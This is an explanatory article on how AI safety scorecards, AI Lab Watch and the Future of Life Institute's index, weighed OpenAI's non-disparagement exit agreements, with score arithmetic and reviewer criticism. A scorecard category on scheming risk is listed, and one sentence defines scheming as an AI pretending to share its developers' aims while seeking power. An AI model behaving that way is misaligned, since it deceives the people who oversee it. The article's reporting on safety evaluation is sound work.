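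The most detailed criticism came from a commenter called Dan H, apparently Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, since he wrote as one of the people working on a California AI bill that the center had co-sponsored. He was surprised that 20 percent of the points for internal governance seemed to be for not using non-disparagement agreements, and that another 30 percent were for whistleblower policies. He recalled that California already had many whistleblower protections, and pointed out that the scorecard had no points for a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee. He also thought the category undervalued older companies like Microsoft and Google, whose leaders can't make decisions alone as easily as the head of a startup.

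Stein-Perlman found the comment very helpful but disagreed with some of its facts, without saying which.

Piper's first report soon made the 20 percent look more reasonable. California's whistleblower protections had not stopped OpenAI, which was based there, from using the exit papers. Such laws mostly help people who report wrongdoing to the authorities, whereas OpenAI's terms also covered ordinary public criticism. A chief risk officer or an audit committee may be very valuable, but outsiders often learn whether they have real power only when someone who worked at the company talks about it.

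But Hendrycks was right that the category had gaps. Half its points went to two criteria about what staff could say or report, and a company could have good policies on both while its chief executive overruled everyone on safety. The revelations showed that non-disparagement agreements deserved some weight, but not whether 20 percent was the right amount.

He also objected that the scorecard gave points for voluntary commitments, which companies can easily break. For secret contracts, though, a commitment may be the best thing outsiders can score, and Stein-Perlman wanted criteria that people could assess objectively. If OpenAI had publicly promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, every departing employee who received one would have known that the promise was false. That would have made the practice riskier for the company, though it wouldn't have guaranteed honesty.

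### How much the criterion could have mattered

The effect on OpenAI's total depends on the weight of the internal governance category. If that weight is *w*, the non-disparagement criterion, worth 20 percent of the category, can change the total by at most 0.2*w*. If internal governance hypothetically made up 10 percent of the total, OpenAI would have lost 2 percentage points by going from full marks to none on non-disparagement, or 1 point by going from half marks to none. Losing all marks for whistleblower policies as well would have raised the maximum loss to 5 points.

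A small drop in OpenAI's score might not have shown on the website, because Stein-Perlman thought the site probably rounded scores down. In that case, a company that fell from 30.9 to 30.1 percent would have stayed at 30. Readers who thought the episode deserved more weight could have changed the weights themselves in a spreadsheet of the scores, which Stein-Perlman had made after a reader asked for it.

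Whether OpenAI had any marks to lose depends on what the criterion required. It may have required a public promise. Stein-Perlman had asked companies for that promise in *questions for labs*, and the AI Lab Watch post on commitments noted that none had made it. If only a promise could earn the marks, OpenAI had none before Piper's report, so the scandal could not have lowered its score.

This is an inference, and Hendrycks's description is slight evidence against it. He wrote of points for "not using" non-disparagement agreements, which could mean that companies got credit unless someone found evidence that they used them. In that case, OpenAI should have lost all its points on this criterion in May 2024. Stein-Perlman may later have given OpenAI partial credit for promising to drop the clauses from its standard exit papers. The episode could therefore have lowered OpenAI's score, left it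 unchanged or raised it slightly, depending on the criterion's exact wording.

After OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI broke up that month, at least one reader asked whether the company's score for its alignment program would fall to zero. Nobody in that discussion asked the same about non-disparagement.

### The 2025 scorecard

Stein-Perlman announced the replacement scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) and wrote that its content had been redone from scratch. Both the questions and the companies had changed since the earlier scorecard, so comparing OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 results can't show how much the exit agreements lowered its score.

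The new version had seven categories, and none of them was named for governance or integrity. The scores that AI Lab Watch gave OpenAI in July 2025 work out as follows:

| Category | Weight | OpenAI's score | Points added to total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 32% | 8.64 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 2% | 0.42 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 37% | 5.18 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 5% | 0.60 |
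| Prep for extreme security | 12% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Risk info sharing | 8% | 32% | 2.56 |
| Planning | 6% | 0% | 0.00 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **17.40** |

The site displayed OpenAI's score as 17 percent, behind Anthropic at 27 and Google DeepMind at 21. "Scheming" here means an AI system pretending to share its developers' aims while working to gain power.

In the final version from September, OpenAI's scores in the first five categories were 34, 3, 35, 9 and 0 percent. With the July weights, these contribute 15.79 points. Adding July's 2.56 points for sharing risk information and zero for planning gives 18.35, or 18 percent. The extra point came mainly from risk assessment and misuse prevention, while the safety research score fell slightly. None of these changes was visibly connected to how OpenAI treated departing staff.

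The descriptions of the seven categories don't mention whistleblowing, employment contracts or what staff may say in public. The closest category, risk info sharing, covers whether companies share information about incidents, risks and capabilities, not whether employees are protected if they contradict the company's account. Even if a detailed criterion in that category did cover staff speech, and had the same 20 percent share as the old non-disparagement criterion, it could have moved the total by only 1.6 points.

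The July table also had an asterisk beside OpenAI's name, with no explanation next to it. Nothing connects the asterisk to the exit agreements, and it may just have been a note about the data.

We can only guess why staff speech lost its place on the scorecard. Stein-Perlman weighted the criteria by how important they currently were for safety and how much "signal" they provided, or roughly how much a score revealed about a company. By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly moved away from non-disparagement agreements, so a criterion about them would probably have revealed less than it would have a year earlier. Stein-Perlman also warned that the list was not exhaustive and that some important things were hard to measure, so a subject's absence didn't mean he considered it unimportant.

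Stein-Perlman had also kept this kind of criticism elsewhere on the site. The commitments page was in a resources section that was, according to the May 2024 post, "not connected to the scorecard". Stein-Perlman seems to have treated the later integrity page the same way, since the scorecard had no category for its incidents. The site could therefore include criticism of OpenAI's conduct that had no effect on the company's percentage score.

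This separation has a drawback, because many people will look at the ranking and never open the other pages. But to include the threat to vested equity in the total, Stein-Perlman would have had to decide how many points of risk assessment it was worth, and any answer would have been fairly arbitrary.

On the homepage, Stein-Perlman had already described the weights and many of the scores as "largely judgment calls" and added, "I endorse the words more than the numbers." When a commenter asked why, in that case, the site had so many numbers, Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than nothing. Another reader called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 37 percent was supposed to mean. Someone who had helped design the site answered the general complaint more modestly, saying the numbers helped people find the parts worth reading.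 That defence of the table seems about right to me, but it's a poor reason to treat 17 or 18 percent as a judgment of OpenAI's character.

Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the website in September 2025 but left open the possibility of returning to it or handing it over to someone else. OpenAI revised its whistleblowing policy in January 2026, too late for either scorecard to take the change into account.

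### An index that counts the episode

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a safety index about twice a year. Its staff, by contrast, include the exit agreements in the evidence they give to reviewers. The institute also used AI Lab Watch's tracking of technical safety research, but not its list of integrity incidents.

The institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) noted that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that OpenAI had done so only after the press revealed "the policy's highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses". This conflates two documents, since the clauses were in the exit papers, not the whistleblowing policy, but the point about timing is fair. The scandal therefore probably helped OpenAI on one measure, because the company got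 credit for a policy it might not have published otherwise.

Later editions still included the episode as evidence. *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), from the winter edition, mentioned OpenAI's "public disputes over non-disparagement and equity-clawback clauses", and the institute repeated the passage in the following summer's edition.

Seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). OpenAI received a C overall, with 2.28 points on a scale where an A is 4.0, down from a C+ the previous winter. One sentence in the new edition still gives it a C+, but the main table and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* both list a C. Anthropic came first with a C+, and Google DeepMind also got a C.

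OpenAI got a C in governance and accountability, compared with a B for Anthropic, a C- for Google DeepMind and a D+ for Meta. Three of the four indicators in that area concern whistleblowing. Reviewers consider how much of a company's policy is public, how good the policy is, and whether staff can in practice raise concerns without retaliation. The exit agreements appear under the last.

The institute's staff scored the quality of each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. OpenAI averaged 5.4, close to Anthropic's 5.7 and Google's 5.6. One item was whether the policy explicitly prevents non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements from blocking safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI got 7 on it, while Anthropic and Google got 9 and Meta got 0.

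The non-disparagement item has little effect on OpenAI's overall score of 5.4. The 29 items fall into five groups, and the overall score is the average of the five group scores. The non-disparagement item is one of seven in its group, so it counts for one thirty-fifth of the total. If OpenAI had received 0 on it instead of 7, its overall score would have been 5.2.

The reviewers' discretion matters more than this arithmetic. They give each company one letter grade for the whole area and can weigh the indicators however they like, so a reviewer appalled by the exit agreements could lower OpenAI's grade substantially. Readers therefore can't work out how much the episode counted. Because the overall grade averages six areas, a difference of one full letter in governance would change OpenAI's total by only about 0.17 points.

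Time has also reduced the episode's importance. The institute tells reviewers to give evidence from the past 24 months twice the weight of older evidence, so that companies benefit from reform. Piper's reports were just over two years old when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. In explaining the grades, the institute wrote that reviewers found OpenAI's record inconsistent with its policy, but it cited a newer example, the dismissal of an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI gave sexual discrimination as the reason for the dismissal.

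Meta's result suggests how OpenAI might have scored if it had enforced its agreements. Meta went to arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir, and she faces fines of $50,000 for each breach of a non-disparagement agreement. Meta's policy scored 4.7 for quality, not far below OpenAI's, but the reviewers said Meta's record was "brought down by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement" and by other efforts to suppress dissent. That record probably explains part of the gap between Meta's D+ and OpenAI's C, though less of Meta's policy was also public.

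Five of the nine companies, including OpenAI, answered the institute's 2026 survey, which had 16 questions on whistleblowing, whereas Stein-Perlman's questions in 2024 got almost no answers. But the institute can't verify what companies tell it, and Axios noted that it has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share those concerns.
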